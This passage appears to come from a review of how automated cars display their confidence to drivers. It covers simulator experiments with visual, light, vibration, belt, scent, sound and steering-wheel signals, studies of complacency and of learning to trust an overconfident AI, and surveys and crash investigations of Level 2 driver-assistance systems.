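One group of drivers saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected. A second saw the car's planned path over the next 3 to 5 seconds, drawn as a green line on the road. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Neither display showed confidence, and the researchers left confidence figures off the boxes to avoid overloading drivers. When the car failed, the pedestrian might have no box around him, or the green line might run straight through him.

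Marking detected objects with boxes is a different way to address confident errors. As the benchmark tests showed, an object that the car's perception system misses has no confidence score, so an uncertainty display might not react to it. A missing box can reveal the mistake, but only to a driver who has seen, for example, a pedestrian and notices that the car hasn't marked him.

Drivers shown the boxes rated their situation awareness 0.6 points higher than drivers with no display, on a scale of up to 7. Adding the path to the boxes lowered the ratings by 0.45 points, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the combined display was too cluttered.

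Trust followed a different pattern, rising by about 16 points with the path alone and about 21 with the path and boxes, compared with no display. These increases are large relative to the experiment's average rating of 46. The displays raised drivers' trust without improving the car, which failed in the same six situations for every group.

The takeover results don't support one explanation that could make this harmless, which is that drivers meant they trusted themselves to notice when the car was wrong. If they had meant that, the displays should have helped them take over. Drivers took over in 186 of 218 recorded events, or about 85%, but the type of display had no significant main effect on their success, and no display had a significant direct effect on how early they acted. The hazard and the light mattered much more, with drivers acting about 1.1 seconds earlier when the hazard was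 in plain view and about 0.6 seconds later at night.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue that the displays helped indirectly. In their statistical model, all three displays raised awareness, and drivers with higher awareness were more likely to take over. The link between awareness and taking over is hard to interpret because drivers rated their awareness after each event. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, a driver who had just avoided a pedestrian might well conclude that she had been paying attention. The paper is also inconsistent about night driving. Awareness is lower at night than by day in its results, but higher in its discussion.

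The lack of a significant effect on takeovers is also weak evidence that the displays didn't help. Only 12 drivers used each display, and the researchers calculated that their design had a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

Other experiments also give little reason to treat trust as a measure of a display's success. Gerber and colleagues report that Beller's uncertain face increased drivers' trust and Helldin's bars reduced it, but that takeovers improved with both. Kunze's heartbeat display lowered trust in fog but did not significantly raise it in clear air. In Hopkins's experiment, both displays raised trust even though the car still failed on every drive.

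### A failure every few minutes

The cars in these experiments failed far more often than anyone would accept on the road.

| Experiment | Drivers per display | Time driving | Failures per driver | What the display showed at the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kunze and colleagues | 17 | 20 minutes | 1 | Highest heart rate, for the previous 40 s |
| Hopkins | 17 or 19 | Four drives of 6 minutes | 8, half of them with a display | Bars below the red line, or a takeover request |
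| Wang and colleagues | 12 | About 5 minutes per event | 6 | A missing box, a path through the hazard, or both |
| Gerber and colleagues | 52 to 54 | 14 minutes | None | – |

Hopkins left the second failure in each drive out of most of her analysis, partly because one of them did not go as she had planned. Before the experiments began, Kunze's participants had 30 to 40 minutes of practice with several emergency manoeuvres, Hopkins's had one failure of each kind, and Wang's had one silent failure. All of these drivers, including those without a display, therefore had good reason to expect failures.

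The direction of this bias is unclear. An owner whose car has driven well for months probably watches it less closely than a volunteer who has just practised emergencies. A display might help the owner more, because she has more attention to regain, or less, because she may have stopped looking at it. Kunze and colleagues included only one failure in their drive because several would not have been representative of real systems. They also cite research showing that people detect a smaller share of failures when failures are rarer.

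Frequent failures also make a display look more trustworthy than it would be on the road. In Hopkins's drives, a failure followed every time the bar fell below the red line, unless the driver took over first, so drivers were right to act on it. Real failures are much rarer, so most drops in confidence would probably be false alarms. Hopkins recommends that future experiments use bars that sometimes fall and recover without a failure.

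Effort may also matter more over time. Kunze's participants particularly disliked having to keep checking the heartbeat display, even though they used it for less than an hour. The researchers doubt that drivers would keep checking it for long in a car that usually drives safely.

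## Experiments with touch, light, sound and smell as channels

Drivers have to take their eyes off the road to read a dashboard display, and they may miss a change if they rarely check it. Kunze (2019), in *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, measured how quickly drivers busy with a tablet in a simulated car looked at the road when the car's uncertainty began to rise. Drivers with a heartbeat display on the dashboard took an average of 7.8 seconds, while those with a light strip near the tablet and a vibrating seat took 2.6 seconds. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 160 metres in the 5.2-second difference.

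### What a channel has to carry

A confidence signal can show how confident the car is, whether its confidence is rising or falling, where the problem is and how urgent it is. A steady light suits the level of confidence, because it can stay on without distracting the driver. Vibration is hard to ignore, so it suits an urgent change but would be tiring as a constant signal. It can also show where the problem is, since people can feel which side of the body it is on. Sound reaches a driver wherever she is looking, but it competes with conversation and music. A smell also reaches her, but it lingers after the situation has changed.

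Uncertainty and urgency are easy to confuse. A car may have very low confidence about a distant object that needs no response yet, or high confidence that it is about to hit something. If the designer uses the same red light for both, the driver can't tell them apart.

### Testing a strip of light

Kunze tested six ways of showing four levels with a half-metre strip of lights on top of the centre console. The 25 participants sat in a driving simulator and kept their eyes on a tablet, so they saw the strip only from the corner of the eye. After seeing all the levels demonstrated, they viewed them again in random order and rated how well each light matched each level. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how logically each kind of change conveyed the car's ability to drive safely and how annoying it was.

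| What changed | Telling the levels apart | Logical | Annoying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the light | Best | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Colour, from blue to red | Second | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| Length of the lit section | Third | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Speed of pulsing | Fourth | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Brightness | Poor | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| Speed of movement | Poor | 5.0 | 3.5 |

Participants could easily tell which part of the strip was lit, but many saw no reason why a light further along should mean a less capable car. Colours were almost as easy to tell apart and made more sense. With every kind of change, participants recognised the lowest and highest levels more reliably than the two in between. If designers add more levels, drivers may therefore be unable to tell some of them apart.

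### Drawing uncertainty on the road

An augmented-reality display makes graphics appear to lie on the road ahead, so a driver can see them without looking down. In *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2018) compared 11 visual variables for such a display, including colour, size, transparency and flashing. They used pictures of a road on an ordinary monitor. Half of the 46 participants saw graphics about the car's steering, and half saw graphics about its speed control. For each variable, participants sorted three pictures by urgency and then rated how well the variable suited its purpose.

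Colour did best. The published averages imply that 42 of the 46 people put the three colours in the expected order, and that the other four reversed only one pair. It also had the highest ratings, at about 80 out of 100. Colour saturation, transparency and flashing speed followed, with ratings between 58 and 68.

Grain, or how coarse or fine a pattern looked, gave the worst result. For speed control, the figures imply that 11 of the 23 people sorted the grain pictures in one order, 10 in the exact reverse, and two in neither. Almost everyone saw a clear scale, but they disagreed about which end was urgent. If a car used this pattern, about half its drivers might feel reassured when they should be worried.

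Conventions from other fields don't necessarily carry over either. Mapmakers can blur a symbol to mark doubtful data, but participants in this experiment tended to see sharper graphics as more urgent.

The sorting test has two weaknesses as evidence about confidence signals. Participants sorted the pictures by urgency rather than by system uncertainty or reliability, because people in a pilot study had struggled with those concepts. They also saw all three pictures side by side, whereas a driver sees one at a time. The experiment shows that red looks more urgent than blue, but it does not show that a driver who sees purple would know how confident the car is.

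The graphics showed steering and speed separately, which could help a driver trust one function more than the other. In another simulator experiment, Kunze tested whether this separation improves takeovers. Twenty people drove once with a display of the car's overall uncertainty and once with separate readings for steering and speed control. The car failed either in a bend with faded lane markings or on a straight road in fog.

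The extra detail made no significant difference to how well people took over. About half preferred it, and the rest preferred the simpler display or were undecided. Perhaps the detail had little effect because drivers had to take back the whole task whichever function had a problem. It might help more in a car where the driver can take over only the steering.

### Vibration means bad news

The 25 people from the light-strip test also tried eight vibration patterns in the driver's seat. After each one, they rated how clearly it conveyed that the car was "struggling more than before" and "struggling less than before". Kunze chose this wording because people in pilot tests had again found "uncertainty" ambiguous. The table shows average agreement on a 7-point scale for four of the patterns.

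| Vibration | "Struggling more" | "Struggling less" |
|---|---|---|
| Growing stronger | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| Growing weaker | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Moving up the seat | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| Moving down the seat | 4.6 | 3.2 |

None of the eight vibration patterns conveyed an improvement better than a deterioration. Even a vibration that faded away suggested that things were getting worse. Kunze concluded that seat vibration should signal only rising uncertainty. Drivers then need another signal that the car's confidence has recovered, or they may stay on alert longer than necessary.

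### Combining light and vibration

Kunze then built a display that combined a light strip with a vibrating seat. The strip was off when uncertainty was very low. As uncertainty rose, it changed colour and grew longer, and at the higher levels it pulsed. Five design experts reviewed the display, and one said that vibration should be reserved for the highest level. After the review, the seat vibrated only at that level.

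In the main test, 24 people each drove once with this display and once with the heartbeat display. The tablet task, the changing fog and the single takeover request at the end were much the same as in the earlier heartbeat experiment.

| Measure | Light and vibration | Heartbeat |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze on the road at the highest uncertainty | 45% | 32% |
| Gaze on the uncertainty display at the same level | 1% | 8% |
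| Lowest time to collision | 3.50 s | 2.50 s |
| Time from request to first response | 1.25 s | 1.99 s |
| Effort reported (higher is more) | 3.1 | 5.2 |

All the differences except the one in response time were statistically significant. Drivers also reported less mental demand and frustration with the new display, and 20 of the 24 preferred it. One driver said they would definitely notice the light growing but weren't confident they would notice a number change, so they had to keep checking it.

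The gain in time to collision is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.8 seconds. The cause is also unclear because the displays differed in several ways. The heartbeat included a number and was behind the steering wheel, while the strip used abstract colours and sat just above the tablet that drivers were looking at. A heartbeat above the tablet might have done nearly as well. No one drove without a display, so the experiment can't show how much either display helped over a takeover request alone.

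Drivers seemed to respond to the level of uncertainty as well as to the final alert. With either display, their trust fell by an average of 17 to 19 percentage points for each step up in uncertainty, and they solved about six or seven fewer search tasks per minute. But Kunze calculated these figures by fitting a straight line through all four levels. Such a line can slope steeply even if drivers mainly distinguish calm from danger and treat the middle levels much alike. This is a serious possibility, because people in the earlier test found the middle levels of light hardest to recognise.

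The vibration had only one level, which signaled that the car had reached its highest uncertainty, so it was closer to an alarm than to a confidence rating. It came on together with a pulsing light, so the takeover results don't show how much of the benefit came from a graded display and how much from one strong alert.

### A belt that points to the problem

Touch can convey more than an alarm if its position also carries information. Krüger and colleagues (2020), in *Feeling Uncertain*, tested a belt with 16 small motors around the driver's waist. When a vehicle was on course to hit the driver's car within 9 seconds, the belt vibrated on the side facing it. The vibration grew stronger as the time to collision, *T*, fell:

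intensity = (9 − *T*) / 9.

At 6 seconds the vibration was a third of the way from its weakest to its strongest setting, and at 3 seconds it was two-thirds of the way. If the sensors could not determine which lane the vehicle was in, the vibration swept back and forth across the possible directions instead of staying in one place. The belt therefore conveyed urgency through the strength of the vibration and uncertainty about the vehicle's position through its spread.

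Fourteen people, all but one men, steered a simulated car at 120 kilometres per hour. In fog they could see only 33 metres ahead, about one second's travel. The table shows the average minimum time to collision with vehicles they approached from behind in their own lane.

| Information from the belt in fog | Lowest time to collision |
|---|---|
| Precise direction, only within 33 metres | 1.24 s |
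| Vague direction beyond 33 metres | 2.59 s |
| Precise direction at any distance | 3.92 s |

All three differences were statistically significant. Drivers also reported less workload with the vague signals than without them. In rain, where they could see well, the vague signals did not raise their workload significantly or lower their satisfaction.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the value of expressing doubt. The driver closed in at about 11 metres per second on slower vehicles travelling at 80 kilometres per hour. A belt that gave no signal until they were 33 metres away gave her about 3 seconds' notice, while the vague signal gave her 9. Most of the benefit may have come from the extra 6 seconds. To test the effect of doubt, Krüger and colleagues would have needed a belt that signalled its best guess of the lane from the same distance as the vague signal, without expressing doubt,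 and was sometimes wrong.

The participants were driving by hand, so the experiment also can't show whether a belt would help someone take over from automation. The belt conveyed uncertainty only about where another vehicle was, not about whether the car might fail to steer round the next bend.

### Smell and sound

*S(C)ENTINEL* (Wintersberger, Dmitrenko and colleagues, 2019) used smell to convey the reliability of an automated car. Krüger and colleagues cite it among studies that communicated uncertainty successfully. Smell should leave a driver's eyes free, but Bodnar and colleagues had earlier found it less effective, though also less disruptive, than other channels for delivering notifications.

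Scents seem better suited to identifying a message than to showing a level of confidence. In *I smell trouble*, Dmitrenko, Maggioni and Obrist used lavender, peppermint and lemon for three driving messages, such as "slow down". In *What did I sniff?*, Dmitrenko, Maggioni and colleagues looked for the best match between four scents and three messages. Lemon and lavender have no natural order, so a driver would have to memorise which one meant lower confidence. A stronger dose of one scent could indicate higher confidence, but the previous dose would have to clear before the driver could notice a decrease.

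Sound can convey a confidence level through pitch or tempo, and words can add a reason. *ATHENA* (2019) proposes natural-language reliability displays for Level 3 cars, after a focus group suggested that such driving does not meet people's needs for security, autonomy and competence. A message such as "lane markings unclear ahead" might help a driver understand a warning on an apparently empty road. But a focus group can show only what people want from a car, not whether they would take over sooner or better with such displays.

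A car could also use sound to represent what it detects, an approach known as sonification. It might play a tone from the direction of each road user it detected, and the tone might waver if the detection was uncertain. As with missing boxes on a screen, a driver would notice a missing tone only if she had seen the road user herself. On a busy street the tones would overlap, and drivers might tire of them as nurses tire of alarms.

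### A steering wheel that gives way

In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation steer together through the same wheel. A motor pushes the wheel toward the angle the car has planned, and the driver can follow the push or resist it. In a simple version,

torque = *K* × (planned angle − actual angle),

where *K* is the stiffness of the guidance. A designer could make *K* rise and fall with the car's confidence. Suppose the car plans to turn the wheel 10 degrees and the driver holds it straight. If *K* is 0.4 newton-metres per degree, she feels a push of 4 newton-metres. If the car becomes less confident and *K* drops to 0.1, she feels only 1.

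A change in steering stiffness has a practical advantage over a light as a signal, because it also changes how much control the driver and the car each have. A driver can overrule the car more easily when it pushes less on the wheel, even if she doesn't consciously notice the change. She has to be holding the wheel, though, so the method would not suit a Level 3 driver who is watching a film.

In this formula, the torque is zero whenever the wheel is already at the planned angle, whatever the stiffness. A driver who agrees with the car, or who lets the wheel turn under her hands, therefore feels no difference between high and low confidence. She can detect the difference only by steering differently from the car, which a driver who trusts the car too much will rarely do.

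A driver who feels the wheel give way may still misread it. Suppose she starts to change lanes while spray hides the next lane from the car's sensors. The wheel yields because the car's confidence is low, but it might yield in much the same way if the car had checked the lane and adopted her manoeuvre as its own plan. She could reasonably take the lack of resistance as permission. Krüger and colleagues describe a similar problem with their belt. If it stayed quiet whenever the driver could see for herself, she might not know whether silence meant that the car had detected no danger or that it had detected one and not reported it.

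None of these touch experiments varied the stiffness of the steering wheel, so they do not directly show how often drivers would make this mistake. A simulator test could compare lane changes in which the wheel yields because the lane is clear with ones in which it yields because the car cannot detect whether it is clear. If drivers checked their mirrors no more often in the second case, the wheel would have made it easier to steer into danger without conveying the car's uncertainty. Adding a light or a brief vibration when stiffness falls might prevent the confusion, but drivers would then be relying on the added signal to interpret the wheel's resistance.

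## Experiments with indicators that are wrong or have become routine

In Kunze's tests of light and vibration, the display correctly tracked the fog, and people used it for a single session. A car owner might use one every day for years. She could rely on a green light so much that she stops watching the road, which is dangerous if the light is wrong. Or she could see it change so often without consequence that she stops noticing it. Researchers have studied these two habits much less than the benefits of a display that works.

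### How complacency develops

Complacency means checking a system less than its reliability warrants. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) explains it as a matter of attention, occurring when a person's own tasks compete with the automated one. Kunze and colleagues, who build on this account, describe how complacency grows when someone starts with high trust. She gives more attention to her other tasks, the automation performs faultlessly, and her choice seems justified. Both experts and novices become complacent, and simple practice doesn't overcome it.

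A driver can miss a failure without being complacent. Suppose failures come at random moments and she has 4 seconds to notice each one. If she glances up every 10 seconds, she will catch about 40% of them. To catch them all, she would have to look up at least every 4 seconds and could do little else. Whether a glance every 10 seconds is enough depends on how often the car fails and how bad the result would be.

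A confidence indicator is easier for a driver to check than the road. She may glance at the indicator, see green, go back to her email and feel that she is supervising the car. But the indicator is a useful check only if it can show low confidence when the car is wrong, which is doubtful if the indicator and the steering rely on the same camera and network.

The review also describes two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the aid did not prompt her. In a commission error, she follows the aid's wrong advice. A false green light could cause either, since the driver may take it as the absence of a warning or as advice that she can safely look away.

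### Learning to discount an overconfident machine

People could protect themselves by learning how much to trust an indicator. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this in *Learning to Trust* with 200 online participants, who each completed 50 trials. On each trial, participants watched moving coloured dots for one second. An AI then said which colour had the most dots and stated its confidence to the nearest 10%. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately saw the answer. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so the stated confidence was the only useful clue.

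The AI was right half the time for everyone, but its confidence followed a different pattern in each of four groups.

| AI's stated confidence | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Participants with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. The reversed pattern was much harder. In that group, 44% of people got 60% or fewer of their judgments right over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

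Li and Steyvers explain the learning with two quantities. Baseline trust, *b*, is a person's tendency to believe the AI whatever confidence it states. Sensitivity, *w*, is how strongly her belief follows the stated confidence. The model combines them in log odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which are 0 at a probability of 50% and about 2.2 at 90%:

log odds of believed accuracy = *b* + *w* × log odds of stated confidence.

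A person with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes every percentage at face value. After each trial, the model computes an error by subtracting the accuracy the person expected from the result (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong). It then changes the person's baseline trust by a fraction of the error, and their sensitivity by a fraction of the error times the log odds of the stated confidence.

Suppose a participant with the overconfident AI starts with *b* = 0.62 and *w* = 0.5, close to that group's estimated averages. When the AI states 90%, she expects it to be right about 85% of the time. If it is wrong, the error is −0.85. With the model's estimated learning rates for this group, she will treat the next 90% as about 75%. She will also treat a stated 50% as 56%, down from 65%, because the mistake lowered her trust in everything the AI reports.

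To learn the reversed pattern, a person has to make *w* negative. The successful learners reached an average *w* of about −2.2. The others ended near zero, so they had stopped following the confidence figures but had not learned to interpret them in reverse.

### Why a driver would learn more slowly

Participants saw about 25 wrong answers in a session of around nine minutes. Now suppose that a car fails once in every 500 hours of automated driving and that its light stays green for one failure in five. A driver who uses the automation for an hour a day would meet a failure under green about once in seven years. (These rates are invented.)

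Until that failure, the learning rule in Li and Steyvers's model would mislead the driver. Each safe trip under a green light gives a small positive error, which raises both her baseline trust and her sensitivity to the light, so she would come to believe her indicator almost completely. Participants learned to doubt an overconfident AI through the same process.

The overconfident AI was also easy to adjust for. It typically stated about 88% confidence when it was right and 50% when it was wrong, so participants only had to raise the level at which they believed it. The published settings imply that only about 2% of its wrong answers had a confidence above the best cutoff. In real systems, the confidence levels for right and wrong answers overlap far more. The AUROC of this AI's confidence would be above 0.99, whereas GPT-5.2's was 0.57 on airline tasks in its ordinary setting. If a system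 states the same confidence for its failures as for its successes, people can't learn to tell them apart by that confidence, however much experience they have.

Li and Steyvers acknowledge that learning would probably be harder with delayed or missing feedback, and that participants could not form their own judgments. A driver can form her own by looking at the road, unless she has stopped looking because the light is green.

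### A health bar over five days

Repeated drives better show what happens once a display becomes familiar. In *Design Implications of Drivers’ Engagement with Secondary Activities During Highly-Automated Driving*, Large, Burnett and colleagues had six people make the same 30-minute simulated commute on five consecutive weekdays. The car drove itself most of the way, and the drivers brought whatever they would want to use on such a journey. They read, watched films, texted and applied nail polish.

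A tablet in the centre console showed a "health bar" for the whole automated system. Green meant all was well, amber meant a minor problem that needed no action, and red meant a major problem that might require the driver to intervene. On routine days the bar drifted at random between green and amber, and nothing followed. On the fourth day the car ran into heavy fog after about 20 minutes. The bar fell quickly into the red, and soon after, an alarm gave the driver 5 seconds to take control.

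Two drivers, one absorbed in an article and the other in a film, missed the falling bar and learned of the problem only from the alarm. Elsewhere in the paper, Large and colleagues write that most of the drivers were unaware until the alarm, so the number may be higher than two. Others made good use of the bar. One put their hands on the wheel when the bar turned red, and another moved a laptop to the passenger seat and kept watching a film.

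How often drivers looked at the bar depended on what else they were doing. One participant often checked it while reading email or Facebook but hardly noticed it while watching videos. The drivers with the highest trust, who most needed the warning, also tended to look at the bar least.

For three days, the drivers had seen the bar turn amber without any effect on the journey, and Large and colleagues had labelled amber as needing no action. The drivers could reasonably have learned to ignore it. The experiment had no group without the bar, so it can't show whether the bar made anyone less attentive. With six drivers, it can only show that people may miss a large, fast drop in a visual display when they have something more interesting to look at.

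Of the five drivers who returned the day after the emergency, two trusted the car much less because it had failed to handle it, while three trusted it more because it had detected its own limits and handed over control in time. Trusting it more is sensible if the car always detects its limits, but one good warning is weak evidence that it will. Large and colleagues expect drivers like these three to become more absorbed in their other activities.

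*A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers' Behaviour* (Large, Burnett and colleagues, 2019) repeated the five-day commute with 49 drivers and added a comparison group. Some drivers saw the status of the car's sensors as green, amber or red, and heard a soft tone each time it changed. The rest saw only whether the car was in autonomous or manual mode. Changes were rare this time and lasted about 30 seconds.

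In the emergency on the fourth day, the sensors turned red and the drivers had 10 seconds to take over. Drivers counted as ready once they had glanced at the road and had at least one hand on the wheel, and those with the sensor display were ready 2.1 seconds sooner than the others. However, they checked their mirrors no more often. Large and colleagues suggest they may have expected the display to point out any obstacles, which would be over-reliance on the indicator.

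Drivers looked at the road for about a third of the automated part of the journey on Monday and less than a fifth on Friday, while their trust rose. The emergency on Thursday did not reverse either trend. These figures combine drivers with and without the sensor display, so they don't show whether the display sped up or slowed the decline. Drivers gained the 2.1 seconds from a red signal that was correct.

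### Failures while displayed confidence is high

An experiment on over-reliance needs a failure that occurs while the indicator shows high confidence, and a comparison group with no indicator. Very few studies have both, and none of the driving experiments described so far tested a confidence display that gave a falsely high reading.

The closest experiment is the vehicle-choice study by Tatasciore and colleagues, which found no overall benefit from showing an adviser's confidence. Its results can be used to estimate roughly how much low-confidence warnings helped and how much high-confidence mistakes hurt.

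| Wrong advice | Share of all wrong advice | Students rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "somewhat confident" | 80% | 74% |
| Labelled "highly confident" | 20% | 64% |
| No confidence shown | – | 73% |

The lower label made students only 1 percentage point more likely to reject wrong advice than students who saw no label. The higher label made them 9 points less likely to reject it. Four-fifths of the wrong advice carried the lower label, so after weighting by frequency, the gain was 0.8 points and the loss 1.8. Students with the labels therefore caught slightly fewer mistakes overall, even though the labels were accurate.

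The overall difference of 1 point could easily be due to chance. The 73% also covers every mission in the other group, and mistakes that the adviser made with high confidence may have been harder for anyone to spot. A fairer test would compare the two groups on the same mistakes. Still, we would expect this pattern if people relax when a machine reports high confidence and are no more careful when it reports low confidence.

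A study of advice given without confidence figures suggests that the form of an indicator could matter. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, examined the first failure after an aid had repeatedly worked correctly, and compared the results with those of people who had no aid. Wrong advice reduced accuracy far more than missing advice did. When an indicator misses a failure, a green light or a screen that reads "95%" gives wrong advice, while a lamp that lights up only when confidence is low gives none. If the result carries over to cars, designers should prefer the low-confidence lamp, though a lamp that stays dark could also be broken.

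Such experiments are scarce partly because each driver can be surprised by a first failure only once. Suppose that drivers without a display miss 30% of failures, and that a false green light raises this to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting even this large effect by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 93 drivers per group. The largest simulator experiment described earlier, by Gerber and colleagues, had 52 to 54 per group. The drivers would also need days or weeks of uneventful driving before the failure.

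### Training, checks and reasons

Some evidence supports training people on failures. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced failures that the aid missed, while others were only told that failures might occur. Those who experienced the misses became less complacent about the alarms and made fewer omission errors. But they were no less complacent about the aid's diagnoses and followed wrong ones as often as before.

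Parasuraman and Manzey's review states that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is a little too pessimistic, since omission errors did fall in this experiment, but the benefit was limited to the kind of failure people had practised. If the same holds for driving, a driver who has rehearsed takeovers after an amber light may be no better prepared for a failure under a green one, and an instructor would have to stage some of those too. It is unknown how long the effect of one such lesson would last in a car that then works for months.

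Another proposal is to make drivers check the road from time to time. Large and colleagues discuss a car that switches off its automation if the driver looks away for too long. They object that drivers would need to know the rule, and that a driver can look at the road while still thinking about a film. Gerber and colleagues tested interruptions that reduced film-watching, but the car in their experiment never failed.

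Prompts during the handover changed what drivers checked. In the 49-driver study, some drivers saw "check for hazards" before the instruction to resume control. In the emergency, 36% of them checked their side mirrors. Of those told only to resume control, 4% checked the left mirror and nobody checked the right. The prompt did not clearly improve their driving in the next few seconds. It also depends on the car detecting that a handover is needed, so it would not help with a silent failure.

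In Tatasciore's experiment, showing students the machine's reasons did not make them any better at rejecting wrong advice. Reasons might help a supervisor catch a confident mistake by spotting a false step, but only if the supervisor can check them, and a driver has only seconds to do so.

Manufacturers are better placed than drivers to discover that an indicator is overconfident. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026), Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues call for developers of robots that work near people to check confidence estimates against observed accuracy and to account for rare but serious events. At the invented rates used above, one driver would encounter a failure while the indicator was green every seven years, but a fleet of 10,000 cars driven for an hour a day would produce four every day. The manufacturer could use those cases to correct the estimate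 for everyone if the cars' logs showed that something had gone wrong. If the car did not detect the failure, the logs might show only a sudden movement of the driver's hands on the wheel, or a crash.

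## Driver assistance on the road: surveys, field studies and crash investigations

Owners have driven Level 2 cars on public roads for years, long enough to form habits that a five-day simulator study can only begin to show. But researchers and investigators have examined cars whose signals are simpler than the displays tested in laboratories. These signals show the driver which function is on and whether she seems to be paying attention, but not how likely the system is to handle the road ahead. The road evidence therefore shows how wide the expectation gap is without a confidence signal. For two crashes, it also shows what the car's software had estimated but did not display.

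### What drivers see

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, describes Ford's BlueCruise system in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026). The instrument panel has one icon for hands-free driving, which works only on certain mapped motorways, and another for driving with hands on the wheel. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's gaze. If she looks away from the road for 5 seconds, she gets a visual alert, usually with a chime. If she keeps looking away, the alerts become more urgent and the car eventually brakes. A separate system warns her with a chime and a message when it detects a hazard ahead.

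General Motors' Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and Tesla's Autopilot all have icons that change colour or shape with the system's status. Super Cruise also has a light bar in the steering wheel. Some cars, including Teslas, have a screen that shows the vehicles they have detected.

None of these signals gives a graded estimate of the system's competence. The hands-free icon looks the same on an empty road by day as it does behind a stopped car at night. The NTSB examined 2022 Fords with the first version of BlueCruise, so newer cars may show more.

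### What regular users believe

*Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 604 US owners, about 200 for each of three systems. Mueller and colleagues conducted it for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers.

| Share of users who | Super Cruise | Autopilot | ProPILOT Assist |
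|---|---|---|---|
| Were comfortable letting the system drive without watching the road | 53% | 42% | 12% |
| Texted at least sometimes with the system on (off) | 49% (14%) | 44% (18%) | 19% (10%) |
| Thought texting was safe with the system on (off) | 60% (2%) | 32% (3%) | 14% (2%) |
| Had needed to intervene suddenly after unexpected behaviour | 25% | 48% | 23% |

All three are Level 2 systems, so the driver must watch the road at all times. Many of these owners did not understand what they still had to do, even though an icon correctly showed that the system was on.

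IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) goes somewhat further than the survey question, which asked whether people felt comfortable, not how often they stopped watching the road. A driver may feel comfortable and still look up at the road. She may also know she is responsible and look away anyway, in which case explaining the rules more clearly would not change much.

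Users' comfort with not watching the road did not track how often their systems surprised them. Super Cruise and ProPILOT Assist users reported sudden interventions about equally often, yet Super Cruise users were more than four times as likely to be comfortable not watching. Autopilot users had about twice as many surprises as ProPILOT Assist users and were still far more comfortable. This suggests that people do not base their trust mainly on how often a system fails.

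One possible reason is that Super Cruise lets people take their hands off the wheel, which could make it seem more capable. But Super Cruise users were also older than Autopilot users, and 90% of them answered by phone, compared with a third of Autopilot users. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that, with their data, they cannot separate the effect of the design from the effect of who buys the car.

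Hands-free driving also made people less ready to intervene. Among users who had needed to intervene suddenly, 53% of those with Super Cruise had at least one hand on the wheel the last time it happened, compared with about 76% in the other two groups.

Among the Super Cruise users who were comfortable not watching, 95% said they felt that way on motorways with free-flowing traffic. Drivers least expect a stopped car there, and the two BlueCruise crashes happened in those conditions, although the users' comfort is reasonable if the danger comes from complicated traffic.

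### What attention reminders change

Attention reminders concern the driver's behaviour rather than the machine's chances of success, but they show how people respond to alerts they regularly get in their own cars. Most respondents had received one, from 62% of ProPILOT Assist users to 90% of Super Cruise users. In each group, at least 73% of those who had received one had been doing something other than driving at the time. Mueller and colleagues asked them whether the reminders had changed how often they did such things.

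| Effect on other activities | Super Cruise | Autopilot | ProPILOT Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did them less often | 7% | 36% | 34% |
| Did them more often | 10% | 19% | 10% |

The reminders apparently improved the habits of about a third of these Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist users. In the Super Cruise group, only about 10 people cut down and 15 did more, out of nearly 150. Yet over half of the full sample in each group called reminders "extremely helpful" for getting drivers to pay attention. People's approval of a signal, like their trust ratings, is weak evidence of whether it changes what they do.

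Only 2% of these Super Cruise users, and 6% of each of the other groups, admitted trying to stop the reminders so that they could carry on. Some had strapped a water bottle to the steering wheel, which the car's sensor registered as the pull of a hand. People may under-report this kind of behaviour, and a driver does not need a trick if a quick look at the road resets the timer.

Observing drivers on the road gives better evidence than asking them to remember what they did. The NTSB cites several studies in which drivers used phones and other devices more, and took longer glances away from the road, with Level 2 automation than when driving manually. These results point in the same direction as the survey's. The drivers had no confidence display, so the studies do not show what effect one would have had.

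### Mode changes on real roads

Road studies also find mode confusion, the problem that icons are supposed to solve. Kim's (2024) thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles*, describes an on-road study with a car that offered several levels of automation, which found confusion around changes from one mode to another. In a follow-up online survey about who people think is driving after they intervene, no single understanding was dominant.

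Part of the difficulty is that carmakers' systems respond differently when a driver steers within her lane. Super Cruise pauses its steering and resumes when she stops steering, Autopilot's steering switches off altogether, and ProPILOT Assist keeps helping. A driver who is used to one system and then changes cars may expect help with the next bend and get none.

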